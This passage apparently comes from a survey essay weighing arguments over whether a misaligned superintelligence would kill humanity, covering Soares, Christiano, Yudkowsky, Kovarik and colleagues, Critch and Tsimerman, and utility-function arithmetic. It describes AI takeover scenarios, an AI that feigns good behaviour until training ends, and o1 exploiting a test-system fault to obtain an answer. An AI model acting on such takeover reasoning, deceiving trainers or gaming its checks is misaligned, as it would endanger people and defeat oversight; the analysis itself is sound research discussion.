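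Soares adds that an AI could burn all life on Earth for fuel. He recalls that living things hold about as much energy per square metre as ten days of sunlight deliver, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. He argues that an indifferent AI would take this energy even though it could get far more elsewhere, because it can harvest both living things and the sun, and it will harvest anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

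In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the energy in the biosphere is negligible. He thinks an AI is much more likely to ruin the climate through rapid industrial growth than to kill people with a Dyson sphere. But he also thinks that protecting people from these side effects would take so few of a powerful AI's resources that even a faint preference about whether they lived would determine whether it protected them.

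### People as rivals

Soares's other main reason for expecting humans to die is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second might be a serious rival. He argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it, especially since they would try to avoid being watched.

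An AI has less reason to kill people for its own security as it becomes more powerful. The argument for mass death assumes that nobody can stop the AI, and such an AI has little to fear from people. It could destroy the factories that make advanced computer chips and guard whatever was left. Christiano considers killing for security quite plausible for a weak AI that is still fighting for control, but he thinks a very powerful one could protect itself from humanity with a negligible share of its resources. Another commenter on the essay suggests that it could assign several superintelligent police to each person.

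Soares could reply that surveillance would use some resources, however few, and that an AI that gives human survival no weight has no reason to use them this way. That is right if killing people would take even fewer resources. But the argument then depends mostly on the AI's complete indifference and very little on the danger people pose to it.

Conflict between AIs may be a more serious threat. If several AIs were fighting over the world, each might need to build faster than its rivals or seize land and materials that people depended on. Finishing a few days sooner might decide which AI got most of the resources, even though it would gain almost nothing for AI systems as a whole. Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expected it to be short, because he thought a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

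Being useful might protect people for a while. Humans keep cows alive because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything they would rather have. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and Soares thinks most of the remaining ones are alive because some people like horses. He expects that a capable enough AI could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need to be paid. If he is right, people can't rely on their labour to keep them alive.

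### What Soares's argument covers

Soares says his essay explains why an AI that was "truly indifferent" to humanity would destroy it. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that to show AI will probably kill everyone, one must also show that it won't care about people at all. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but the essay doesn't argue for this. Christiano, by contrast, thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

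Their exchange also shows how the choice of baseline affects which questions people investigate. Soares wrote that he hadn't thought much about whether humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because it mattered little compared with making the physical universe wonderful. That is reasonable if the baseline is the best attainable future. One commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the stars, and that telling them they will almost certainly die requires evidence on this point. Soares doubted that people would keep those priorities if they thought carefully. He also said that he meant his predictions of death literally, and that he thought a humanity confined to the solar system was unlikely.

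### Goals that involve people

An AI that isn't indifferent to people might still kill them. Christiano suggests that an AI might dislike humans. It might want Earth in particular to become a giant data centre, or be so impatient to spread through space that it wouldn't wait for people to move to safety. An AI with goals like these could kill people even if it would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

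An AI that cared about people in slightly the wrong way could also kill them. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy instead of keeping the originals. He compares this with people who want to preserve nature but might change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals. Such people would prefer a nature reserve without predators to a real one, even though it would exclude animals such as wolves.

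Here the fragility of value affects whether living people survive. An AI whose goal is to see smiling humans has a reason to keep people alive as long as real people are the best source of smiles. It loses that reason once it can make something that fits its goal better, such as microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Replacement is not inevitable, though, because no copy would satisfy a goal that referred to the particular people alive at the time.

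Some goals of this kind would leave people alive but worse off than they are today. Stuart Russell's example is an AI that gives people tumours to test cancer cures. A truly indifferent AI would have no reason to do that. Measured against the present baseline, an AI that takes an interest in people is therefore more dangerous than one that ignores them if its interest leads to lives worse than death.

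### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the prediction of death as a general hypothesis, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It holds that if an agent pursues almost any specified goal to the extreme, humanity will go extinct. They discuss a weak version, in which extinction has to follow only in the limit of extreme optimisation. This version could be true even if no real AI could ever optimise that hard, and it doesn't specify how much optimisation would be dangerous.

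Value fragility predicts that an optimised future will be worth little, whereas this law predicts that everyone will die. The law may apply even to goals that sound modest. An AI that wanted only one paperclip could always make it slightly safer by adding another layer of defences, and at the extreme those defences might use up the Earth.

Kovarik and colleagues give a representative argument for the law, with four premises:

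- People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- Without other constraints, an imperfect goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
- Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also be likely to resist disruptions that they could survive, which might give the AI a reason to kill them first.
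- A sufficiently powerful AI would get round any restrictions that people placed on it.

An imperfect goal might not lead to disruption that kills everyone, because an AI with such a goal is not necessarily indifferent to people. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of being alive might still protect nearly everyone whom doctors would consider alive. Thorstad's AI that overvalues green tea also has an imperfect goal. A defender of the law can answer that "to the extreme" means the AI will eventually find something that fits its flawed concept better than living people do. This answer applies the extremal Goodhart argument to the AI's concept of a person, and it has the same weakness.

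Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. They ask what a formal model would have to include to test the argument. They compare this with a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still can't help settle the dispute, however accurate in other ways.

They set out conditions that any informative model of the extinction argument must meet:

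- Its designers must have built or chosen it because it resembles the real situation, at least roughly. Chess is a good model of the game of chess but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.
- Human concepts must not be basic parts of the model. If the AI simply chooses between two buttons labelled "help" and "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of defining them.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. Many virtual worlds fail this test because most of the objects in them are inert.
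- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A crash in a boat-racing game might kill the captain, but it doesn't represent the end of humanity.
- The AI must have some realistic way to get round restrictions.

A rigorous proof would also require a model simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. A model too complicated for this could still be useful for experiments.

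It is hard for a model to be both informative and solvable. The real world meets all the conditions for an informative model, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. Simple puzzles are solvable because they leave out most of what the argument is about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't meet the conditions for an informative model, because health and leisure are basic variables in it and the robot can only adjust them. Its theorems may be good evidence about incomplete goals without testing whether such goals would lead to extinction.

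Experiments may require people to build increasingly powerful AI, which could kill them if the law is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. A lack of proof would then be poor evidence of either safety or danger, so anyone who is confident either way must be relying on informal argument.

They also suggest that researchers could divide the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. The heat calculation does this for one part, testing whether industry on a large enough scale would kill people without having to represent an AI.

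### Deaths without a single AI in charge

Soares focuses on a powerful AI pursuing a goal, as do Kovarik and colleagues. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) cover a wider range of possibilities in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which excludes extinction through falling birth rates. They sort cases into five categories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Every case fits at least one category, and they illustrate each category with an invented scenario.

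| Who intends to kill? | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy takes over the land and resources that people need |
| States | Automated armies retaliate against each other until a border conflict becomes a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a deadly disease |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity to end plans an attack with the help of AI |
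| AI | AI systems seize power and later kill the people they have been looking after |

A case counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. Neither the states in the war scenario nor the company that releases the disease sets out to end humanity. The states want to defeat their enemies, and the company has a vaccine for its own staff.

In the scenario least like the usual picture of a takeover, nobody sets out to kill people. Robots become common, many people befriend them, and some countries give them legal rights. They join the workforce as legal persons, and AI politicians win elections because they are better at the job. Humans become a small minority of consumers and voters. In one region after another, solar panels and machine infrastructure become more profitable than farming, while pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. People protest, machines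 kill some who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

No single AI has decisive power in this story, and none of them needs an extreme goal. The story still needs something like the premise that human survival carries no weight, but the premise now applies to markets and elections instead of one mind. That premise is the least convincing part of the scenario. The robots pledge to give their earnings to charity, and the AI politicians are unusually attentive to their constituents, so it is hard to see why almost none of them would pay to feed starving people. Critch and Tsimerman say only that the moral case for preserving humans has little political force by then. They offer the scenarios as possibilities to guard against and don't estimate how likely they are.

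In the scenario where AI systems intend to kill, two of them seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A large part of humanity dies in the war that follows, but the survivors' lives are pleasant and entertaining, and many of them fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them content. The survivors don't notice that the AIs are building an economy that doesn't need human workers. When it is ready, the AIs harvest the biosphere, including the people, for fuel and building materials. Until then, the survivors might have thought they were better off than people are today, so comfort in the years after a takeover would be weak evidence that people were safe.

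## How the predicted outcome moved from dull futures to human extinction

Yudkowsky had predicted deaths before he wrote *Value is Fragile* in 2009, though that essay warns of a future that is "dull" and "pointless". Someone who compared only the essay and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, could easily think that he had changed his prediction, because the book has mass death in its title.

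### Made out of atoms

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. He imagines an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He says this would kill humans unless the AI specifically took into account its effects on living things. The AI would neither hate nor love you, he adds, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

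That sentence became one of the best-known lines in AI safety. It goes back at least to Yudkowsky's (2006) draft of August 31, more than two years before *Value is Fragile*.

The chapter predicts that people would lose the lives they have, so it uses the present baseline. The prediction depends on the AI's power and its lack of regard for people, and it would hold for an AI whose goals were nothing like human values. Yudkowsky describes what such an AI would do if somebody built it, which leaves open how likely that is.

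### Readers who didn't mind being replaced

The imaginary critic in *Value is Fragile* thinks only a bigot would object to a galaxy of non-human agents. This critic has already accepted that humans may die out, so predicting human extinction would do little to persuade them.

Yudkowsky argues instead that the replacement would be worthless, something "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". He says he used to share the critic's outlook, having grown up on science fiction in which the villains enslaved aliens for not looking human. The ideal baseline suits this argument because the critic cares how good the future will be and doesn't mind who lives in it.

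Yudkowsky addressed a similar audience in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle roughly any intellectual task. The publisher's six-page version is titled *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Some researchers thought a single moral value would be enough to guide a superintelligence, and others thought people shouldn't constrain their creations at all. Yudkowsky replied that a "positive outcome" is much more complicated than the phrase suggests. He argued that if AI inherited nothing from human values, the result would be worthless even to researchers who didn't consider their own values particularly human.

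When someone announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that efficient optimisers do get bored while exploring unfamiliar options. Another asked whether that was like saying they get hungry if they need to eat to live. Both comments are about what an AI would value, and neither depends on whether it would kill anyone.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* also describes the likely result of ignoring human values as "perhaps just a dull, boring loss". It then gives the example of a badly built AI that might turn people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm", in which case they would still exist in some form. Almost everyone would think that future fell far short of what it could have been. Whether the blobs would be worse off than people are today depends on whether there is more to a good life than pleasure.

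Other people in the same community were already predicting extinction. *A Primer On Risks From AI*, an early LessWrong introduction, warns that AIs will have simple goals that don't automatically respect human values, and that humans will be helpless to stop them. It concludes that human extinction is a likely implication. The passage doesn't explain why pursuing those goals would kill people, but the reading list that follows includes Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which does.

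### Two fates in one book

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses both kinds of outcome under different names. In "perverse instantiation", an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. For example, an AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. In "infrastructure profusion", an AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, and people die because it uses their bodies and surroundings as materials.

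Bostrom bases his argument that humanity could easily go extinct on three premises. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, it could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire more resources. Value fragility isn't one of these premises. It is more relevant to his example of an AI that implants electrodes in people's brains to make them happy, because that AI's goal includes happiness but leaves out nearly everything else people want from their lives.

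The people with electrodes would be alive and contented, so the question about the blobs applies to them too. Under Bostrom's definition, both outcomes could count as existential catastrophes.

### From a condition to a forecast

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky says that developers are on course to build an AI that kills everyone, and he puts the probability at roughly 1.

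He also insists he isn't asking for an AI with exactly human values. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and he would accept an AI that could carry out some enormously powerful task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The 2022 standard is very different from that of *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future that doesn't inherit human morality in detail would be nearly worthless. Suppose an AI took over the universe for its own purposes and left ten thousand people alive on an island. This would be an almost complete failure by the 2009 standard but a success by the 2022 standard, read literally.

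Yudkowsky's point is about the difficulty of preventing extinction, and he presumably doesn't think the island would be a good result. He believes that anyone who could make total extinction less than nearly certain could get the chance of it under 5 percent with slightly more effort. This assumes that people would survive only if developers had some control over the AI's behaviour. If a misaligned AI spared people for its own reasons, their survival would show much less about how well its developers had done.

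The premises behind the forecast are mostly about engineering. People usually solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again, but a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone who might learn from it. Developers therefore have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope its good behaviour continues once it is strong. Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He also expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so the leading developer cannot just wait.

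He also says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months, using simple ideas that nobody has thought of yet. If that is right, the number and complexity of human values can't be the main obstacle. A defender of fragility could answer that the textbook might contain a simple method for getting an AI to learn complicated values, but the complexity would still be manageable for anyone who knew the method.

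MIRI later gave the essay a new introduction with a shorter argument. It argues that AI is dangerous because an AI can have almost any goal, nobody knows how to give it the right one, and many different goals would lead it to seek resources and control (instrumental convergence). The introduction repeats the point about atoms and adds that a paperclip maximiser would lose some paperclips by leaving you alive. Soares quotes the original line in *But why would the AI kill us?* and says that none of his points are particularly new.

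### Interviews and a book for the public

In 2023 Yudkowsky took the forecast to much larger audiences through podcasts. Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, called its interview "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky", and the title of the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview included "Why AI will kill us". These titles were blunter than those of his essays, but he was making the same prediction as in *AGI Ruin*.

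*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to the Bankless interview, disputes Yudkowsky's claims about how minds learn. For example, it argues that human learning is more specialised than he suggests, and that human brains differ from other primates' mainly in scale. Someone could agree with all of this and still think a future without boredom would be worthless.

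Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book combines the two predictions. They claim that AIs with strange drives would want a basically valueless world. This is close to the old fragility argument, but here it helps explain why an AI's plans would have no place for people. Their conclusion that everyone dies also requires that the AI be able to take over and have no reason to spare anyone. The book's companion website treats the deaths and the empty future that follows as separate losses.

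### Emphasis, audience and confidence

| Text | Predicted outcome | Baseline | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | The AI kills people by rearranging matter | Present | A very powerful AI has no specific regard for people |
| *Value is Fragile* (2009) | A dull and pointless future | Ideal | The AI's goals lack a crucial human value |
| *Complex Value Systems* (2011) | A future worthless even to people with cosmopolitan values | Ideal | A good outcome is too complicated for a simple goal to capture |
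| *Superintelligence* (2014) | People live in artificial bliss, or die out | Ideal for the bliss, both for extinction | The AI pursues a badly chosen goal, or needs resources |
| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Everyone dies, almost certainly | Present | Developers don't know how to control the AI and can't learn from a fatal failure |
| Interviews (2023) | Everyone dies | Present | Much the same as in *AGI Ruin* |
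| *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) | Everyone dies, and the future is then probably empty | Both, separately | Training produces strange drives, and the AI can take over |

In this chronology, the prediction of extinction comes before the prediction of dull futures, so it can't have started as an exaggeration of it. Yudkowsky made both predictions for years and seems to have chosen between them according to his audience. In 2008, he described an AI that would be fatal to humanity to readers interested in global catastrophes. By early 2009, he was arguing with people who might welcome non-human successors, and he told them those successors would be dull. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he is contradicting people who believe AGI would be "survivable", so he writes about survival.

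The audience is only part of the explanation, because Yudkowsky also became far more confident. His 2008 prediction depended on somebody building an AI with no regard for people. By 2022 he thought this was nearly bound to happen unless developers changed course. That forecast relied on new premises about training methods, competition and the lack of second chances, which don't follow from the claim that value is fragile.

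### What did the older argument say was difficult?

Matthew Barnett, who also commented on Carlsmith's essay, thinks MIRI's account of its argument has changed in another way. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he says MIRI's authors used to regard two separate tasks as hard. One was to specify human values by writing a function that could score any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. The other was to build an AI whose goal was to get a high score.

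Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had nearly solved the first task. People could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He concluded that MIRI should be more optimistic than before, though he didn't claim that anyone had solved the second task.

His evidence includes a story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the cartoon where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

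Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part had always been getting something into the AI's preferences, and complex human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared GPT-4's progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but was never impossible for lack of them.

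Barnett answered that this was aimed at a claim he hadn't made. He had said explicitly that MIRI never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values. He was interested in whether people could use that understanding. An AI that merely understood their values might lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 would state its judgements when asked, and developers could build those judgements into another system.

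One of MIRI's defenders objected that a programmer could just as easily write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good". Someone else replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning.

Another exchange was about why values should be harder to instil than knowledge. An AI with poor reasoning will make mistakes in economics, chemistry and much else, so training tends to correct it. According to the MIRI side, nothing similar corrects an AI with the wrong preferences. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will let it calculate more digits later, it can do just as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds. A critic replied that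 developers control the training and can penalise bad behaviour as precisely as they penalise factual errors. That is true of behaviour they can observe, but the AI that wants digits of pi behaves perfectly until training is over.

The older texts partly support each side. The broom is a story about a badly specified objective, and Barnett is right that Soares presented it as a serious part of the problem. But *Value is Fragile* describes a paperclip maximiser that would keep making paperclips however well it understood morality, which supports Yudkowsky's account. In one reply, writers on the MIRI side concede that they should have been more explicit about "inner alignment", the task of making an AI actually adopt the goal its designers chose. Yudkowsky also admits that nobody at MIRI expected anything like GPT-4, so they had not worded their explanations with such a system in mind.

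Barnett's evidence weakens the claim that human values are hard to describe more than it weakens the prediction of extinction. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter could have a perfect description of human values and still use people's atoms for something else.

One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when asked what is good. The MIRI authors often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition". Soares doubted that a language model trained only on texts from before 1990 would come up with an idea like that on its own.

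This is a serious limitation under the ideal baseline, because an AI that shapes the whole future according to today's opinions might miss most of what people would eventually want. The present baseline is much easier to meet. GPT-4 could identify killing everyone as terrible without extrapolated volition, and Barnett points out that in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky himself asks only for an AI that won't kill everyone.

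## Whether a misaligned AI would pay the small cost of keeping people alive

An AI might recognise that killing everyone is terrible and still have no reason to avoid it. People would survive under a misaligned AI with effectively all power only if it wanted something that their survival serves, and wanted it enough to give up whatever sparing them required. Writers on both sides of this question mostly agree that the AI would have to give up very little, and disagree mainly about whether it would have such a motive.

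### What would it cost?

Christiano guesses that such an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Most of the gain would come from avoiding delay. He thinks keeping Earth livable would slow industry by closer to a month than a year, or by only hours or days if AI progresses as abruptly as MIRI's writers expect. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on AI takeover for Redwood Research, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month.

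The longer an AI waits to set out into space, the less of it the AI can reach, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of range. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by Ord that each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 60 billion, which is well within Christiano's range. The loss is larger if alien civilisations are also expanding, because they take what the AI hasn't reached. Matolcsi thinks the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, and puts the loss in that case at no more than one part in a hundred million a year, or about one part in 1.2 billion a month.

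An AI could also keep people alive without preserving much else. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would use the most resources of any option, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter would use less. Scanning their brains and running them as software, or "uploads", might use a trillionth or less. He counts an upload as a death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection, and Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them.

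These options differ greatly in how well off they would leave people compared with today. A family in a shelter on a dead planet would be alive, but probably much worse off than now. So even if an AI would keep people alive in the way that takes the fewest resources, that is only weak evidence for the outcome in which people live comfortably but hold no power.

### A low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the size of the solar system doesn't protect people. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but won't send unless he wants to.

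Random generosity would hardly help. If Arnault gave away his fortune $77 at a time, he would make about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible gifts. But an AI that wanted people to live would need little of the solar system's energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion would need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, although growing the food would take much more.

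Several commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to give a little to the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he chooses which causes to give to, and still gives nothing to a particular stranger.

One commenter thought a more important difference was that people would be asking to keep something they already have. Since people exist, an AI that takes over has to do something about them, whereas it never has to consider most of the other ways it could use a billionth of its resources. The AI is therefore much more likely to have preferences about humans than Arnault is to have preferences about a random stranger. But those preferences could also be hostile.

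Another commenter imagined how a future AI might answer people who begged it to let them keep Earth. It would ask why they deserved a planet more than the many AI models that came before it. It would also remind them that humans had wiped out many harmless species and made nature reserves mostly where the land was worth little. Someone replied that parks probably make up at least as large a share of Earth's land as Earth does of the planets' total mass.

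Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument that superintelligences will leave people alone because space is big. He allows that an AI with some fondness for life on Earth would leave a gap for sunlight to reach it. Christiano accepts that an AI with no such fondness might kill people for a trivial gain. They disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have any fondness for life on Earth.

### Could people pay for their own survival?

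People might hope to buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they end up with the same food but work only 25 and 45 hours.

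But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land. Freedonia could make even more hot dogs by taking it. Similarly, an AI might gain something from trading with people but more from taking their sunlight for its own use.

One commenter on *The Sun is big* objected that using force would also have drawbacks for an AI. People would fight back, and other AIs might learn to distrust it. It would also gain little from the atoms in human bodies, since it could easily get atoms elsewhere. The United States could occupy Costa Rica, but even an easy invasion would be irrational if the United States lost more than it gained. By the same reasoning, even a very small loss from killing people could deter an AI if the gain was smaller still.

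The commenter's opponents answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anybody noticed the attack, with almost no effort. The commenter expects such technology to arrive gradually and spread widely, so that people would have defences by then. This disagreement is about how far one AI could get ahead of everyone else, not whether it cares about people, and it matters less the more completely the AI has already won.

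### Slight care picked up in training

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on doing so. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year, and people would spend far more on preserving the environment, or on showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks humans as a whole would spend more than a millionth of their resources on kindness.

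He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent confident that an AI would be less than a trillionth kind. He finds this confidence surprising because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

He also gives reasons to expect some kindness in AIs. If their preferences are a jumble of many separate desires, as human preferences are, kindness has many chances to be among them. A desire that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources barely affects the agent's success, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. And developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for treating people well.

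Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. For instance, early humans needed to trade favours, and they understood other people partly by empathising with them. He thinks machine learning is very unlikely to repeat these accidents. Christiano replies that the number of accidents counts against this conclusion. If ten different things each made humans a bit kinder, kindness doesn't depend on any one of them, and other minds would probably have some causes of their own.

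Christiano finds one argument for a difference between humans and AI persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives before our ancestors were clever enough to work out when kindness benefited them. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, and enough training on cases where kindness is a serious handicap would remove that kindness. He doubts that ordinary training contains many such cases.

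Nobody can check these arguments against a powerful misaligned AI, so the estimates vary widely. Greenblatt guesses an 85 percent chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting compensation from other agents as well as the AI's own preferences. A reader who says they share many of his intuitions could not go above 10 to 15 percent, and put the chance of care that comes from training at only about 1 percent. The reader argues that developers who managed to instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. That is plausible if developers have to instil care on purpose, but less so if, as Christiano suggests, traces of it tend to appear by themselves.

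### How much a little care would buy

Even if everyone agreed that an AI would care about people a little, they might disagree about whether anyone would live, because "a little" can mean different things. Suppose the AI divides all its resources between its own project, which gets a share p, and humans, who get a share h, so that p + h = 1. Let e = 10⁻⁶ be the weight it gives to humans. Either of these utility functions could describe an AI that cares about people a millionth as much as about its project:

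U = p + e·h

U = ln p + e·ln h

With the first function, the AI loses one unit of utility and gains a millionth of a unit when it moves one unit of resources from the project to humans. This is a net loss however little humans have, so the AI gives them nothing. It would still give them nothing if e were one half. Its choice changes only when e exceeds 1, and then it gives humans everything.

The logarithms in the second function mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The AI gives resources to humans until the last unit is worth the same in either use, which happens when 1/p = e/h. Since p = 1 − h, this gives

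h = e / (1 + e),

or almost exactly one millionth. If the resources are the Sun's energy, that is about 2,200 times the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts. Any weight above roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would pay for Earth's sunlight.

People are safe in the second case because the AI places a large value on the first resources they receive. It would not be enough for the AI to be so rich that it hardly misses a millionth. If only the project has diminishing returns, so that U = ln p + e·h, humans again get nothing. When the AI has nearly everything, giving up a billionth of its resources still lowers its utility by about a billionth of a unit, and the benefit to humans adds only a millionth of that.

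The logarithm is an extreme way to represent this, because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero. An AI with this function would do almost anything to avoid leaving humans with nothing, however small e was. A square root is milder. If U = p + e·√h, humans get e²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the total. That is almost 10¹⁴ watts, which is far less than the sunlight that reaches Earth but about five times the world's energy supply in 2025.

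The AI might also care about a particular outcome instead of an amount of resources. For example, it might add e = 10⁻⁶ to its score if Earth keeps its sunlight and nothing otherwise. Giving up that sunlight would lower its score by only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI would let it reach Earth.

| Utility, with e = 10⁻⁶ | Humans' share of the Sun's energy | What that would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| p + e·h | None | Nothing |
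| p + e·√h | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Shelters, but not a sunlit Earth |
| p, plus e if Earth keeps its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | A sunlit Earth and nothing more |
| ln p + e·ln h | 10⁻⁶ | Earth's sunlight about 2,200 times over |

A commenter on *The Sun is big* describes something close to the first row. Other things being equal, an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human, but if unconstrained it would fill the world with computer chips, which it values more. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes describes something closer to the third row, an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. It would lose as many points by killing eight billion people as it would gain by using eight million stars, so it would spare them, but it wouldn't give them a star of their own.

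All the AIs in the table give humans the same weight, e, so a dispute over which row is realistic is about the form of the utility function. Christiano and Soares's dispute over what training leaves behind is about whether e is above zero at all. If it is zero, humans get nothing in any row. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but each needs a different kind. One could learn whether an AI cares about people by watching whether it ever gives anything up for them. The form of its utility function would show only in how its choices change as people have less and the AI has more, and nobody can yet observe an AI that has almost everything.

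### Goals that need few resources

An AI's project might also gain very little from extra resources. Carlsmith's example was an AI that could get 99 percent of what it wants from a very small amount. Suppose the project is worth p/(p + m), with m = 10⁻¹². Its value then comes within 1 percent of the maximum of 1 with about a ten-billionth of all resources. If this AI also gives humans the simple weight e·h that got them nothing before, it will keep about a thousandth of its resources for the project and give people the other 99.9 percent. If e is zero, it will keep everything, because more resources still add slightly to the project's value.

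Matolcsi thinks an AI might care only about its own survival, protecting its reward signal, or finishing one large task. He expects people could get a much better deal from such an AI than from one that wants every star, because the first would lose little by leaving the rest of the universe to them.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will be dealing with easygoing superintelligences. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was given a hacking exercise, but the target had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the answer.

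His more technical argument is that laziness might not last. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a hard-working successor. And an AI with a hundred desires would have a reason to surround the Sun if more energy could always satisfy even one of them a little better.

Some commenters answered with examples from board games, such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It often gave away points near the end of a game it was sure to win, because it aimed to maximise its chance of winning and not its margin. So a very capable system doesn't always take everything it can. But AlphaGo gave away only points that couldn't affect the result. An AI that aimed to be as certain as possible of finishing its task might still treat people as a slight risk, much as the AI whose goal was to make one paperclip kept adding defences.

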